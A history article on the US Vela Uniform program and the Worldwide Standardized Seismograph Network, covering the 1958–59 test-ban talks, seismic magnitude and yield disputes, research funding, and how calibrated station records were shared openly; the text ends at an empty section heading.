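# Vela Uniform and the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network: how open test-ban data let outsiders check governments

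## The 1958–1959 test-ban talks and what seismology could not yet do

Vela Uniform was a US Department of Defense research program, begun in 1959, on how to detect underground nuclear explosions and tell them apart from earthquakes. It paid for the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN), about 120 stations around the world with identical instruments. Anyone could buy the stations' records for the cost of copying them. Seismologists outside government used these records, and those of later open networks, to check official claims about Soviet, Russian and Chinese nuclear tests.

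The program grew out of a failed negotiation. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT), which would forbid nuclear explosions everywhere, and they asked scientists whether a country could test underground without being detected. No one could say for sure, because seismologists, who study earthquakes and the waves they send through the Earth, had almost no records of nuclear explosions. By the end of 1959, Soviet and American scientists were drawing opposite conclusions from the same few records.

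### Waves, magnitude and yield

A seismograph measures the motion of the ground. In the usual design, a heavy mass hangs on a spring inside a frame fixed to the Earth. When a seismic wave arrives, the frame moves with the ground while the mass lags behind, and the instrument records the difference between their motions as a wavy line called a seismogram.

The fastest seismic wave is the P wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the deep Earth much as sound travels through air. Surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth, arrive later and are usually larger. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that earthquakes and explosions produce these waves differently. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction, so the first movement of the P wave should be a push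 at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of the Earth's crust slip past each other, so some stations record a push first and others record a pull.

Seismologists calculate the magnitude of an event by measuring the height of a chosen wave on the seismogram, correcting it for distance and the peculiarities of the station, and taking the logarithm. An increase of one unit means ten times the ground motion. Magnitudes measured on P waves are written mb, and those measured on surface waves Ms. Yield is the energy of a nuclear explosion, in kilotons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons. The formula for converting magnitude to yield has to be calibrated with explosions of known yield, and in 1958 seismologists had almost no data for this.

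Monitoring also requires both detecting a seismic event, which means noticing and locating it, and identifying it as an earthquake or an explosion, which is harder. Wind, ocean waves and traffic keep the ground in constant slight motion. A signal that barely rises above this noise may be strong enough to detect but too weak to show whether the ground first moved away from the source or toward it. The smallest event a network can identify is therefore larger than the smallest it can detect. The frequency of earthquakes adds to the difficulty.

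Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton US test under a Nevada mesa on 19 September 1957, was the first underground nuclear explosion to keep its radioactive products fully contained. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the government announced it beforehand so that stations across the United States and Canada could try to record it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US weapons program, then told the public that instruments had picked up the explosion no farther than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. Scientists who knew better protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a seismogram from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the Alaskan record for that day has numerous other wiggles about as large as Rainier's. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves of that size,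 so a single wiggle is weak evidence until someone has matched it with others from the same event at other stations.

### Geneva, 1958: a world network designed from one explosion

Radioactive fallout from tests in the air had made a ban popular, but the US government would sign nothing without a working system of control, while the Soviet government wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists settle the technical questions. A Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with delegates from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other.

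The delegates agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder because, if the debris stayed buried, seismic waves were the only means of detection, and Rainier was the only contained nuclear explosion anyone could offer data from. The delegates accepted a single criterion for identification, the direction of the first P-wave movement. If the ground at any station first moved toward the source, the event would be classed as an earthquake.

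The number of stations needed depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify. Two young American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, estimated that getting a clear first movement at five stations for 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110, spaced to pick up sound waves from explosions in the air, and would have left underground tests to existing earthquake stations. The Western side objected that, by its estimate, the earthquake stations could detect and identify only 5 percent of events of one kiloton or more and 50 percent of those of five kilotons or more. It also objected that nobody could rely on stations run by a suspected violator, because at most stations a technician could turn a recorded push into a pull by switching a few wires.

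William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed the compromise, which was to design the system for explosions of at least five kilotons instead of one. The final report recommended 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, with a cluster of about ten seismometers and perhaps 30 specialists at each land post. Even this system would leave between 20 and 100 events a year of five kilotons or more unidentified, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

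In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA described a difference in approach that would harden a year later. The Soviet scientists argued from simplified theory and made detection look easy, while the Western scientists argued from statistics and stressed the difficulties. The Soviet Nobel laureate Semenov once remarked that some experimental evidence must be wrong because it conflicted with his theories. But Scoville also thought the Soviet side wanted agreement badly enough to accept a plan that would have put 15 to 20 internationally controlled posts on Soviet soil. The conference closed with a joint finding that an effective control system was technically feasible, and diplomats began negotiating on 31 October.

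### The same records, read two ways

The finding lasted about four months. In October 1958, before a US pause in testing took effect, the United States fired a series of shots called Hardtack II. One historian counts seven underground nuclear explosions among them and another counts eight. The new records made the Geneva system look much weaker. American seismologists decided that Rainier's magnitude had been nearer 4.06 than 4.25, because the seven best stations close to the test had given unusually large readings. A lower magnitude meant that an explosion of a given yield had to be distinguished from more earthquakes, since small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The seismologists also found that a first movement had to be three times as high as the noise, not twice as they had thought, before they could read its direction reliably.

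In January 1959 the US delegation told its Soviet counterpart that the Geneva system would reach its 90 percent mark only at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, testified to Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, compared with the Geneva estimate of 20 to 100.

For months the Soviet side would not discuss the new data. It finally sent its seismologists to Geneva in November and December 1959 for a meeting called Technical Working Group 2. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who went through the verbatim records, describes a quarrel over nearly every step from recording a seismic signal to drawing a conclusion from it.

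The dispute began with the Benioff seismograph, which the Americans had used and considered the best available for short-period waves. The Soviet experts objected that it was not the instrument specified in 1958, that it distorted signals, and that the Hardtack data were therefore irrelevant. The Americans answered that no existing seismograph, including Soviet ones, met the 1958 specification.

The two sides then disagreed about which data to use. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to drop two Californian stations that had given very low readings for Blanca, the largest underground shot of the series, at about 20 kilotons. He also wanted to drop every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, because a layer of slower rock in the upper mantle bends waves away from roughly that range and leaves a "shadow zone" of weak signals. Romney insisted on using all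 the data. Blanca's average magnitude was 4.8 by the American method and 5.1 by the Soviet one.

The two sides then fitted different lines to the relation between magnitude M and yield Y in kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At 20 kilotons these formulas give similar magnitudes, 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2, a gap of more than half a unit. The disagreement was therefore almost entirely about small explosions, and the Soviet fit left out the smaller explosions. The gap mattered because it changed the estimate of how many earthquakes a year exceed the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000. The American formula raised the number to 25,000, while the Soviet experts lowered it to 7,400 and then, in their final report, to 3,000. Both formulas were also based only on Nevada explosions. Equal explosions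 in different rock can have quite different magnitudes, which would become important in the later dispute over a 150-kiloton limit.

During the talks, the American delegation presented the theory of decoupling, which held that a country could muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear explosion by detonating the device in a large underground cavity. The Soviet scientists dismissed the theory as speculation, but it raised the standard for verifying any treaty, because a monitoring system now had to be able to detect tests that a state was trying to hide.

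Barth finds that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed sharply about whether a ban was a good idea. Hans Bethe supported one and Albert Latter opposed it, but both argued the US side in the talks. Barth does not conclude that anyone lied. The US delegates had broad terms of reference but no orders to disagree, and nothing in the record suggests that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were limited enough to support both readings, and each side adopted the one that suited its government.

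The American estimates turned out to be much too high. Romney had told Congress that the world has about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but Richards and Zavales put the figure at about 7,500. Romney had also expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that nobody could tell from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was close to zero. Richards and Zavales give little weight to the Soviet complaint about the Benioff, but they take other Soviet criticisms more seriously. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Blanca and Logan, the next largest shot, were calibrated well enough to measure a magnitude. But the Soviet count of 3,000 was based on no better measurements, so the American errors don't show that it was right.

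### The Berkner panel and a small science

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, had already set up a Panel on Seismic Improvement in the first days of 1959 to advise on the weakness of the data. The physicist Lloyd Berkner led it, and four of its twelve members (Bethe, Romney, the seismologist Frank Press and the statistician John Tukey) served in the US delegation at Geneva that autumn.

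In its first report the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) observed that the Geneva system relied mainly on one phenomenon, the direction of the first P-wave movement, and that all estimates of its performance came from a small sample of shots in similar conditions. It then listed ways to do better without more manned posts:

- Long-period surface waves, which the 1958 plan had neglected, could mark at least a quarter of events of five kilotons or more as earthquakes.
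- A hundred seismometers at each post in place of ten would make signals stand out from the noise 1.5 to 2.5 times as clearly.
- Unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions would help greatly with events as small as one kiloton.
- Seismometers in deep holes might improve the detection of weak signals tenfold, if engineers could get them to work there.

The panel's other proposal had more to do with seismology itself than with the treaty system. The Conference of Experts had suggested new instruments for the world's existing earthquake stations. The Panel on Seismic Improvement wanted this done within a year, by the United States alone if necessary. Its fuller report in March recommended putting modern instruments in 100 to 200 existing stations as soon as possible. The State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959) lists the main recommendations that accompanied this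 one: a centrally funded and directed program of basic seismological research in university, private and government laboratories; a separate program to develop and test monitoring equipment; and a series of experimental explosions.

Standard instruments would have removed some of the working group's disputes, but they would not have made it agree. If every station has the same seismograph with a known response, nobody can reject a reading because it came from the wrong kind of instrument, and differences between stations' readings provide information about the Earth.

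The panel outlined spending of about $18 million a year on research and instruments, and $12 million more in each of two years for the explosions. Before 1960, Richards and Zavales report, pure seismology in the United States received only about $0.7 million a year in national support. Only a few tens of institutions in the world practised it, and outsiders rarely saw their data, which were mostly on paper. A typical instrument covered a narrow range of frequencies and could not record both strong and weak signals, so a station set for distant explosions would fail to record large earthquakes. Estimates of how many shallow earthquakes the Soviet Union had each year were extrapolated from the records of 1932 and 1936. When researchers used newer data in 1962, the estimated number above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 to about 40.

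An outsider who doubted either delegation's calculations in 1959 would have had trouble repeating them, because the seismograms were spread across dozens of archives and many came from stations whose instruments nobody had properly calibrated.

Press, then at Caltech, saw early how the panel's proposal might help. In *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test Ban*, a 1960 talk, he called the re-equipping of the world's stations the "giveaway" program and compared it to giving a hundred large telescopes to observatories around the world. He hoped that a researcher in some remote country would use the new equipment to find a better way of detecting explosions. He also said that geophysics would gain even if the negotiations collapsed.

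They did collapse, as far as underground tests were concerned. Nobody built the Geneva network. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Mark Daley, in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article on what arms control can teach people who want to monitor AI, remarks that neither number came from an expert with a seismograph. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government would put up with. The negotiators settled for a partial ban, and the comprehensive one took another 33 years to reach signature:

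- **1963, Limited Test Ban Treaty.** It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing country's territory.
- **1974, Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT).** It bans US and Soviet underground weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons.
- **1996, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT).** It bans all nuclear explosions, of any size and in any place, but has not entered into force.

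## Vela Uniform: who was paid to do what, 1959–1971

On 2 September 1959, nearly three months before Technical Working Group 2 met in Geneva, the Defense Department acted on the Berkner panel's advice and assigned the work to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). ARPA was a small office the department had created in February 1958 in response to the first Soviet satellite. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), ARPA signed Order 102 a few weeks later, paying the Air Force to begin the research. The research aimed to detect smaller explosions, distinguish them reliably from earthquakes, and develop methods of on-site inspection. Inspection also required locating events more accurately, since a team on the ground can search only a small area.

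Vela Uniform was the part of Project Vela that dealt with detecting underground tests. Vela Hotel covered satellites, and Vela Sierra covered ground-based instruments for detecting explosions in the air and in space. Underground detection came first. According to a history that ARPA commissioned from Richard J. Barber Associates in the 1970s, this was because experts thought underground tests were the hardest to detect and because the office that drafted the plans worked mainly on that problem. Herbert York, the Defense Department's head of research, resisted the satellites. He thought their advocates had badly underestimated the cost and that preparing for Soviet tests behind the moon was nonsense. The department approved a modest satellite program only at the end of 1960. According to Sandia Lab News (2023), the Air Force oversaw the design and launch of the satellites, and the Atomic Energy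 Commission supplied their instruments. The Barber history concludes that satellite detection turned out to be simple and cheap.

### The budget

Charles Bates, one of the officials who ran Vela Uniform, told petroleum geologists in January 1961 that the project had cost $10 million in its first fiscal year and that spending was now running at about $66 million a year. In that talk, *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961), he called it the largest Earth science project then under way in the United States. ARPA's whole budget that year was just over $200 million.

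The figures for later years cover different activities. The State Department's formerly secret *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965* gives one total for all of ARPA's treaty-monitoring research. The National Research Council's figures for the 1970s cover only ARPA's seismic research and the development of arrays (groups of linked seismometers).

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
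|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $10 million | Vela Uniform |
| 1961 | $66 million | Vela Uniform, annual rate of spending |
| 1964 | $51 million | All ARPA research on treaty monitoring |
| 1965 | $62 million | The same, as proposed |
| 1970 | $31 million | ARPA seismic research and arrays |
| 1971 | $20 million | The same |

The National Research Council puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or roughly $20 million a year. That was nearly thirty times the roughly $0.7 million a year that pure seismology had received before 1960. But much of the money bought equipment, including the arrays and the standard stations. A better measure of how the academic field changed is the $6 million or so a year that universities received from ARPA until 1983, about nine times the earlier national total.

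### The recipients

ARPA had about seventy professional staff for all its programs, so it relied on other agencies to place contracts and supervise the technical work. Because no single institution in the country could have handled all of Vela Uniform, ARPA divided about forty major contracts among several agents, each responsible for a technical area. Bates invited unsolicited proposals from American and foreign companies and non-profit organizations.

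The Air Force was the most important agent. The Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which ran the government's largely classified monitoring of foreign tests, mostly paid companies to build and operate systems. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid universities and technology companies for basic research. Among the civilian agencies, the Coast and Geodetic Survey installed and ran the standard stations, and the Geological Survey studied the Earth's crust.

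ARPA, through AFTAC, paid United ElectroDynamics, a typical contractor, to run a data analysis center in Alexandria, Virginia. The company's *Semi-Annual Technical Summary Report* (1962) gives the contract's value as $2,877,000 for October 1961 to June 1963. The contract was a small part of ARPA Order 104, Vela Uniform's main order, which DARPA's *AO History* lists at about $47.9 million.

University contracts paid for students as well as research. *Charles Archambeau* (Barth, 1998) records the memories of a seismologist from a poor mining family who entered the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1959 and later worked at the Alexandria center. Archambeau said that most of his classmates could not have afforded Caltech either, and that they paid their way by working as research associates on Defense Department contracts. They included Don Anderson, Nafi Toksöz and David Harkrider,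 who all became prominent seismologists. The program also paid for research at Columbia's Lamont Geological Observatory, such as *Research Directed Toward the Use of Long and Intermediate Period Seismic Waves* (Alsop, 1964), which compared how surface waves spread out from nuclear explosions and from small earthquakes.

### Seven nuclear explosions

Between 1963 and 1971 the United States set off seven nuclear explosions for Vela Uniform, in line with the Berkner panel's request for experimental shots:

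| Explosion | Date | Place | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoal | 26 October 1963 | Near Fallon, Nevada | 12 kilotons |
| Salmon | 22 October 1964 | Mississippi | 5.3 kilotons |
| Long Shot | 29 October 1965 | Amchitka Island, Alaska | 80 kilotons |
| Sterling | 3 December 1966 | Mississippi | 0.38 kilotons |
| Scroll | 23 April 1968 | Nevada Test Site | Under 20 kilotons |
| Diamond Dust | 12 May 1970 | Nevada Test Site | Under 20 kilotons |
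| Diamond Mine | 1 July 1971 | Nevada Test Site | Under 20 kilotons |

Shoal was designed to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. A seismogram reflects the source, the rock the waves crossed and the instrument that recorded them, and these effects are hard to separate. If an explosion and an earthquake happen in nearly the same place, their waves take nearly the same path to any given station, so most of the difference between the two records there must come from the sources. The planners therefore chose an area with frequent earthquakes, in a granite range about 48 kilometres southeast of Fallon, and placed the device 369 metres down. The comparison could not be perfect, because earthquakes usually begin several kilometres deep, and depth also changes the signal.

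Salmon and Sterling tested decoupling, the muffling of an explosion in a large cavity, which Soviet scientists had dismissed as speculation. John DeNoyer, a Vela manager at ARPA whom Barth interviewed, favored a test ban and pushed for an experiment to settle the question. Salmon was packed tightly in a thick salt dome so that its energy passed straight into the salt, and it left a cavity about 34 metres across. Two years later Sterling exploded inside that cavity. Its seismic signal was about one seventieth as strong as that of an equal explosion packed tightly in salt, so from far away its 380 tons looked like five or six tons. The theory was right, although hiding a larger explosion this way would take a larger cavity, which someone would have to dig without attracting attention.

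Long Shot gave seismologists a large explosion with a known time and place in one of the most active earthquake regions on Earth. The last three shots were less useful to outsiders, because a yield given only as "under 20 kilotons" is too imprecise for calibration.

### The large arrays

When a wave from a distant event crosses an array, it reaches each seismometer at a slightly different time. Analysts shift the records to line up the signal and then add them together. The signal grows in proportion to the number of seismometers, while the noise, which differs from one to the next, partly cancels. With N seismometers and completely unrelated noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is about √N times that of a single seismometer. Going from ten seismometers to a hundred should then improve the ratio by a factor of about 3.2. The Berkner panel had expected a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5, because the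 noise at neighboring seismometers is partly alike.

ARPA tried the idea on a huge scale with the Large Aperture Seismic Array in Montana, which began operating in 1965 with 525 seismometers spread over about 200 kilometres. Robert Frosch, the ARPA official behind it, had worked with similar arrays for underwater sound. Archambeau told Barth that academic seismologists thought the array was far too large. The Earth's crust is much less uniform than seawater, so a wave changes shape as it crosses the array and the records no longer add up neatly. Romney also objected, but Frosch's side answered that he had never tried it. Archambeau conceded that arrays became a powerful tool, but said ARPA could have learned the same thing for much less money. Smaller arrays in Alaska and Norway followed, and *VELA network evaluation and automatic processing research* later assessed how well they could detect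 and identify events.

### What the public could read

Much of Vela Uniform was open from the start. ARPA's *Project Vela Proceedings of Symposium, October 1960* contains eighteen papers, including accounts of the planned station network and the planned explosions. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Developments in the field of detection and identification of nuclear explosions* (1962) contains 440 pages of congressional hearings from the previous July. Bates and Pakiser's *Vela Uniform as of Early 1963* (1963) summarized findings on the crust, the upper mantle and seismic noise for working geologists. ARPA also approved for public release a bibliography of seismology arranged by the program's research areas.

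The government kept secret most of what its own monitoring system recorded and concluded about Soviet tests. According to the State Department's table, the Air Force spent about $50 million on treaty monitoring in 1964, nearly as much as ARPA spent on research.

The agency that sponsored or managed a piece of research usually decided who could have the report, so no single office drew the line between open and classified work. For example, *Some Contributions of the Vela Satellite Program in Space Research* (Axtell and Potter, 1965) describes satellite launches that ARPA paid for, but the Air Force division that managed the satellites handled outside requests for the report. AFTAC controlled its own records, and the Atomic Energy Commission had legal authority over information about weapons, including yields. A university seismologist could therefore publish a new way to identify explosions,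 but could not use AFTAC's records to check what AFTAC said about a Soviet test. Archambeau recalled that most seismologists could not judge Romney's testimony to Congress because the evidence for it was classified.

### Did the money buy agreement?

In *The Politics of Seismology* (2003), Barth argues that military money changed the size of the discipline, the questions seismologists studied and their loyalties. The budgets leave little doubt about the change in size. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes seismology before Vela as dependent on a handful of dedicated people with few resources, and Archambeau said that Vela made the field grow enormously.

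Vela's effect on which questions seismologists studied is harder to judge. Archambeau listed several subjects that grew under Vela, including tomography, which uses the travel times of waves to map the Earth's interior, and the physics of seismic sources. But he credited this growth to the scientists' own interests rather than to instructions from Washington. The government's requests for proposals covered almost every topic a seismologist could think of, and he found it hard to name any work that would not have been relevant. The Defense Department could influence the field without distorting it much, because it needed to know most of what seismologists already wanted to study.

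Barth's claim about loyalties matters most to whether seismologists could later check their own government. There is evidence that dependence on the Pentagon discouraged dissent. Archambeau said seismologists could lose contracts if officials thought them disloyal, and that some former friends avoided joint work with Soviet scientists in the 1980s for this reason. Another seismologist, James Brune, objected to government contracts because he thought officials were misusing the research and did not want a solution. Archambeau held a security clearance and spent four or five years on a six-member panel that reviewed AFTAC's work. He wrote a classified report criticizing how AFTAC and the CIA had handled alleged Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit, and then lost his place on the panel. He said AFTAC always got the results it wanted from the other members.

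Yet Vela supported some of the government's most persistent critics. Archambeau named himself and two other seismologists, Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes, as the main advocates of a test ban in the mid-1970s. Vela had paid for Archambeau's doctorate, and Evernden had worked inside AFTAC. Jack Ruina, a former director of ARPA, told Barth that Evernden had contributed more to solving the detection problem than the rest of the program put together. Archambeau called this silly, since Evernden had built on work that Vela paid for. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, Sykes says he started with natural earthquakes, moved gradually into test monitoring and testified at five or more congressional hearings. He met resistance from very conservative officials, particularly at DARPA, as ARPA had been renamed.

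The timing also counts against the simplest version of the claim. Vela had barely begun to spend money when American and Soviet scientists split along national lines at Geneva in 1959, as Barth himself showed, so its funding cannot explain why the American scientists agreed with one another that year. Earlier Air Force money may have influenced some of them, since Romney had worked for an Air Force contractor since 1949 (Barth 1998, *Oral history interview with Carl Romney*). The Pentagon also had no single position for scientists to be paid to support, because DeNoyer favored a test ban while managing part of Vela.

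Much of this rests on Archambeau's memory, thirty years later, of disputes he took part in. His view that Romney cared little about solving the detection problem is a rival's opinion, and Barth's notes do not include Romney's answer. His praise for Vela is more convincing because it came from someone AFTAC had dismissed. He also rejected the idea of a conspiracy to keep the problem unsolved. Fear of losing contracts probably kept some seismologists quiet, but nobody has counted how many. The program did train people who could challenge the government's claims, and they could do so without its permission as long as they could get records from outside AFTAC.

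## How the standard stations worked and how their records were shared, 1961–1967

The Coast and Geodetic Survey, which had run earthquake observatories for years, installed and managed the standard stations that the Berkner panel had asked for. A special committee of the National Research Council guided the design. According to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, the committee wanted reliable, proven instruments that needed little further development. The new part was giving every station the same equipment and calibrating it every day.

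### Inside a station

A standard station had six seismometers in two sets of three. Each set had one instrument for vertical motion, one for north–south and one for east–west. The short-period set responded best to ground motion that repeats about once a second, such as the P wave from a distant explosion. The long-period set responded to motion that takes 15 seconds or more to repeat, including surface waves.

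The designers deliberately left a gap between the periods the two sets recorded, to avoid microseisms. These are the constant ground motions that ocean waves cause all over the world, most strongly at periods of about 3 to 9 seconds. An instrument sensitive to every period would have recorded them on top of the signals. If the ground swayed by only a thousandth of a millimetre, for example, an instrument with a magnification of 50,000 would draw a line swinging 50 millimetres to either side, hiding a small P wave. Leaving out that band let a station run both sets at much higher magnification.

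The short-period seismometers were Benioffs, the type that Soviet experts at Geneva had rejected. The long-period ones used the Press-Ewing design. *Maurice Ewing, Frank Press, and the long-period seismographs at Lamont and Caltech* (2014) traces that design to the Lamont Geological Observatory in the early 1950s, where the Defense Department paid for the work. A small firm in Pasadena, California, began making Press-Ewing seismometers for sale in 1958.

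Neither type needed an electronic amplifier. The motion of the seismometer's mass relative to its frame generates a weak current in a coil. The current flows to a galvanometer, a second, very light coil that hangs on a fine thread and has a small mirror attached. It twists this coil, and the mirror deflects a beam of light that draws a line on photographic paper wrapped around a turning drum. A tiny twist moves the spot of light a long way across the paper. The seismometer and the galvanometer each have a natural period, the time the instrument takes to swing back and forth once when left alone, and the two periods together determine which ground motions the system magnifies most.

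| | Short-period set | Long-period set |
|---|---|---|
| Seismometer period | 1 second | 15 or 30 seconds |
| Galvanometer period | 0.75 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Magnification | 3,125 to 400,000, for 1-second waves | 750 to 6,000, for 15-second waves |
| Paper speed | 60 mm per minute | 15 or 30 mm per minute |

A switch set the magnification, with eight settings for the short-period instruments and four for the long-period ones, each double the one before. The relative response to different periods stayed almost the same at every setting. A quiet inland station could use a high setting, but a station on a small island needed a lower one because of the surrounding surf.

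Each sheet was about 30 by 90 centimetres and held one day's record from one seismometer. A short-period drum moved the paper at 60 millimetres per minute and turned once every 15 minutes, so a full day filled 96 lines about 3 millimetres apart. A seismologist could see the whole day at a glance and measure any part of it with a ruler. But a large earthquake threw the light across dozens of neighbouring lines and could make part of the sheet unreadable. Anyone who wanted the record as numbers for a computer had to trace it by hand, which the National Academies called slow and not very accurate.

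Timing mattered as much as amplitude because seismologists locate an event by comparing when its P wave reached different stations. P waves travel at about 8 kilometres per second just below the Earth's crust, so an error of one second can misplace an event by several kilometres. According to the National Academies, observatories had no reliable way to keep time until crystal clocks became readily available after the Second World War. The standard station's crystal clock was accurate to one part in ten million, or less than a hundredth of a second per day. It controlled the speed of the drums and printed time marks on the paper, and every 12 hours the equipment added a radio time signal as a check. One second took up one millimetre on a short-period record, so the reader's eyesight limited the precision of the timing more than the clock did.

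The electrical system accepted a wide range of voltages at 50 or 60 cycles per second, so the same equipment could run in almost any country. Batteries could keep it going for eight hours if the power failed.

### The calibration pulse

At the beginning and end of every record, the station sent a small current through the seismometer to push its mass with a known force. The line on the paper jumped and then settled back. The height of the jump showed the magnification, and its shape showed how the instrument responded to waves of different periods. No earlier network had widely calibrated its records this way.

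*World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network* (Peterson and Hutt, 2014), a guide for people working with the old records today, explains how to use the pulses. The US Geological Survey (USGS) published it from an unfinished draft of the 1970s. A reader measures the jump, looks up the current that caused it, and calculates the magnification. The short-period instruments need a further correction, which depends on how far the line overshoots its resting position on the way back.

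The calibration pulse also helped address a concern raised at Geneva, that switched wires could make a push look like a pull on the record. If someone reversed the wires between a seismometer and its galvanometer, the pulse would also appear upside down. A cheat could reverse the calibration circuit too, but an accidental reversal would usually be visible on the record.

### From a line on paper to a magnitude

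Seismologists calculate P-wave magnitude with the formula

mb = log(A/T) + C

where A is the amplitude of the ground motion, T is the period of the wave in seconds, and C is a correction for the distance and depth of the event. The logarithm is to base 10. The seismogram gives the height of the line, which is the ground motion multiplied by the magnification, so the first step is to divide.

Suppose a P wave with a period of one second makes the line swing 5 millimetres from its resting position, at a station with a magnification of 50,000. That is one of the settings for which USGS (2014) gives a detailed response curve. The calculation has three steps:

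1. Ground motion: 5 mm ÷ 50,000 = 0.0001 mm, or 0.1 micrometres.
2. Amplitude over period: 0.1 ÷ 1 = 0.1, and its logarithm is −1.
3. Magnitude: with A in micrometres, take C as 6.8, a reasonable value for a shallow event several thousand kilometres away. Then mb = −1 + 6.8 = 5.8.

The magnification marked on the switch applies only to waves with a one-second period. For other periods, the reader has to take the magnification from the response curve.

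If a second station at the same distance also shows a 5-millimetre swing, but its switch is at 100,000, the ground there moved only half as much, 0.05 micrometres, and the magnitude is 5.5. The difference of 0.3 is real and may reflect the rock under one of the stations. A seismologist who assumed that both stations had the first station's magnification would calculate 5.8 for each and conclude that they agreed.

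The size of the error is easy to work out. If *a* is the height of the line and M the magnification, the formula becomes

mb = log a − log M − log T + C

so a magnification that is wrong by a factor of *k* changes the magnitude by log *k*. One step of the switch is a factor of two, or 0.3 magnitude units, as much as the gap between the American and Soviet averages for Blanca. The whole range of the short-period switch is a factor of 128, or 2.1 units. Averaging over many stations reduces errors that fall randomly in both directions, but it cannot remove a mistake common to most of them. Any error in the magnitude also carries over into an estimate of the explosion's yield.

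Calibration depended on careful work by the station staff, who ran the daily routine, and by visiting technicians. Until 1967 the network's budget paid for a technician to visit each station about once a year for repairs and a fuller calibration.

### From the darkroom to the buyer

Staff developed each day's six sheets in a darkroom at the station and later sent them to the United States in batches. The Charles Darwin Foundation's *Seismograms* describes, for example, how the foundation, which runs a research station in the Galápagos, built quarters for a seismograph on a cliff there in 1963 with the Survey's support. The next spring it installed the instruments and a second generator to run them. The foundation sent its records to the Survey every month and received microfilm copies in return. Its archive still has that film, as well as three decades of letters and reports about technical,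 practical and bureaucratic problems.

The Survey set up a copying center in Washington while installing the stations. The center later moved to Asheville, North Carolina, and then to Boulder, Colorado. The sheets were too large for ordinary microfilming, so the Survey commissioned a special system. According to Glover's 1983 guide to the collection, *Catalog of Seismogram Archives*, the system's high-resolution cameras accurately preserved the scale of the originals. Without an accurate scale, users could have read arrival times from the film but not measured magnitudes. Until mid-1978 the copies came on 35-millimetre film or as 70-millimetre "film chips", one record to a chip.

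If all 120 stations had worked perfectly, they would have produced 720 sheets a day, or about 263,000 a year. *The Albuquerque Seismological Lab WWSSN Film Chip Preservation Project* (2019) puts the number of chips made from the records of 1962 to 1978 at about 3.7 million. That is roughly 224,000 a year, or 85 percent of that maximum, even though the network was incomplete in the early years and some stations broke down or closed.

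Anyone in any country could order copies from this one center for a nominal charge. By 1983, and possibly earlier, the center required payment in advance, but it also let U.S. and foreign seismologists use the film collection for free if they arranged a visit. A researcher who wanted only the vertical short-period record of one explosion from 50 stations could order just 50 chips.

The service was slow by later standards. At a station that sent its records monthly, the oldest sheet in each batch was about four weeks old when it left for the United States, and the center then had to film it and fill the order. Buyers probably waited a couple of months or more after an event for records from remote stations. This was too slow to alert anyone promptly to a test, but the delay hardly mattered to a researcher checking a claim that governments would argue about for years.

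Large laboratories bought nearly all of the network's film, and the seismological laboratory in Pasadena collected more than 18,000 rolls covering 1964 to 1975. A government library acquired those rolls in 2009 (USGS, 2010). Legacy Seismic Data's *World-Wide Standardized Seismographic Network* lists other sets at the Lamont observatory, the British Geological Survey and the University of Tokyo's Earthquake Research Institute. Once several institutions had copies, some of them abroad, the US government could not have altered or withdrawn a record without leaving copies that contradicted it, although nobody seems to have designed the system for that purpose.

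The Boulder center kept the paper originals from stations that the Survey and its successor agencies operated themselves up to 1973, and the USGS kept later ones. For stations run by other institutions, the film is often the easiest version to find. The film scans in USGS's *World-Wide Standardized Seismographic Network Film Chip Scans* (2025) are still open to all and free of copyright, and they include records of 156 nuclear explosions.

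### Building the network

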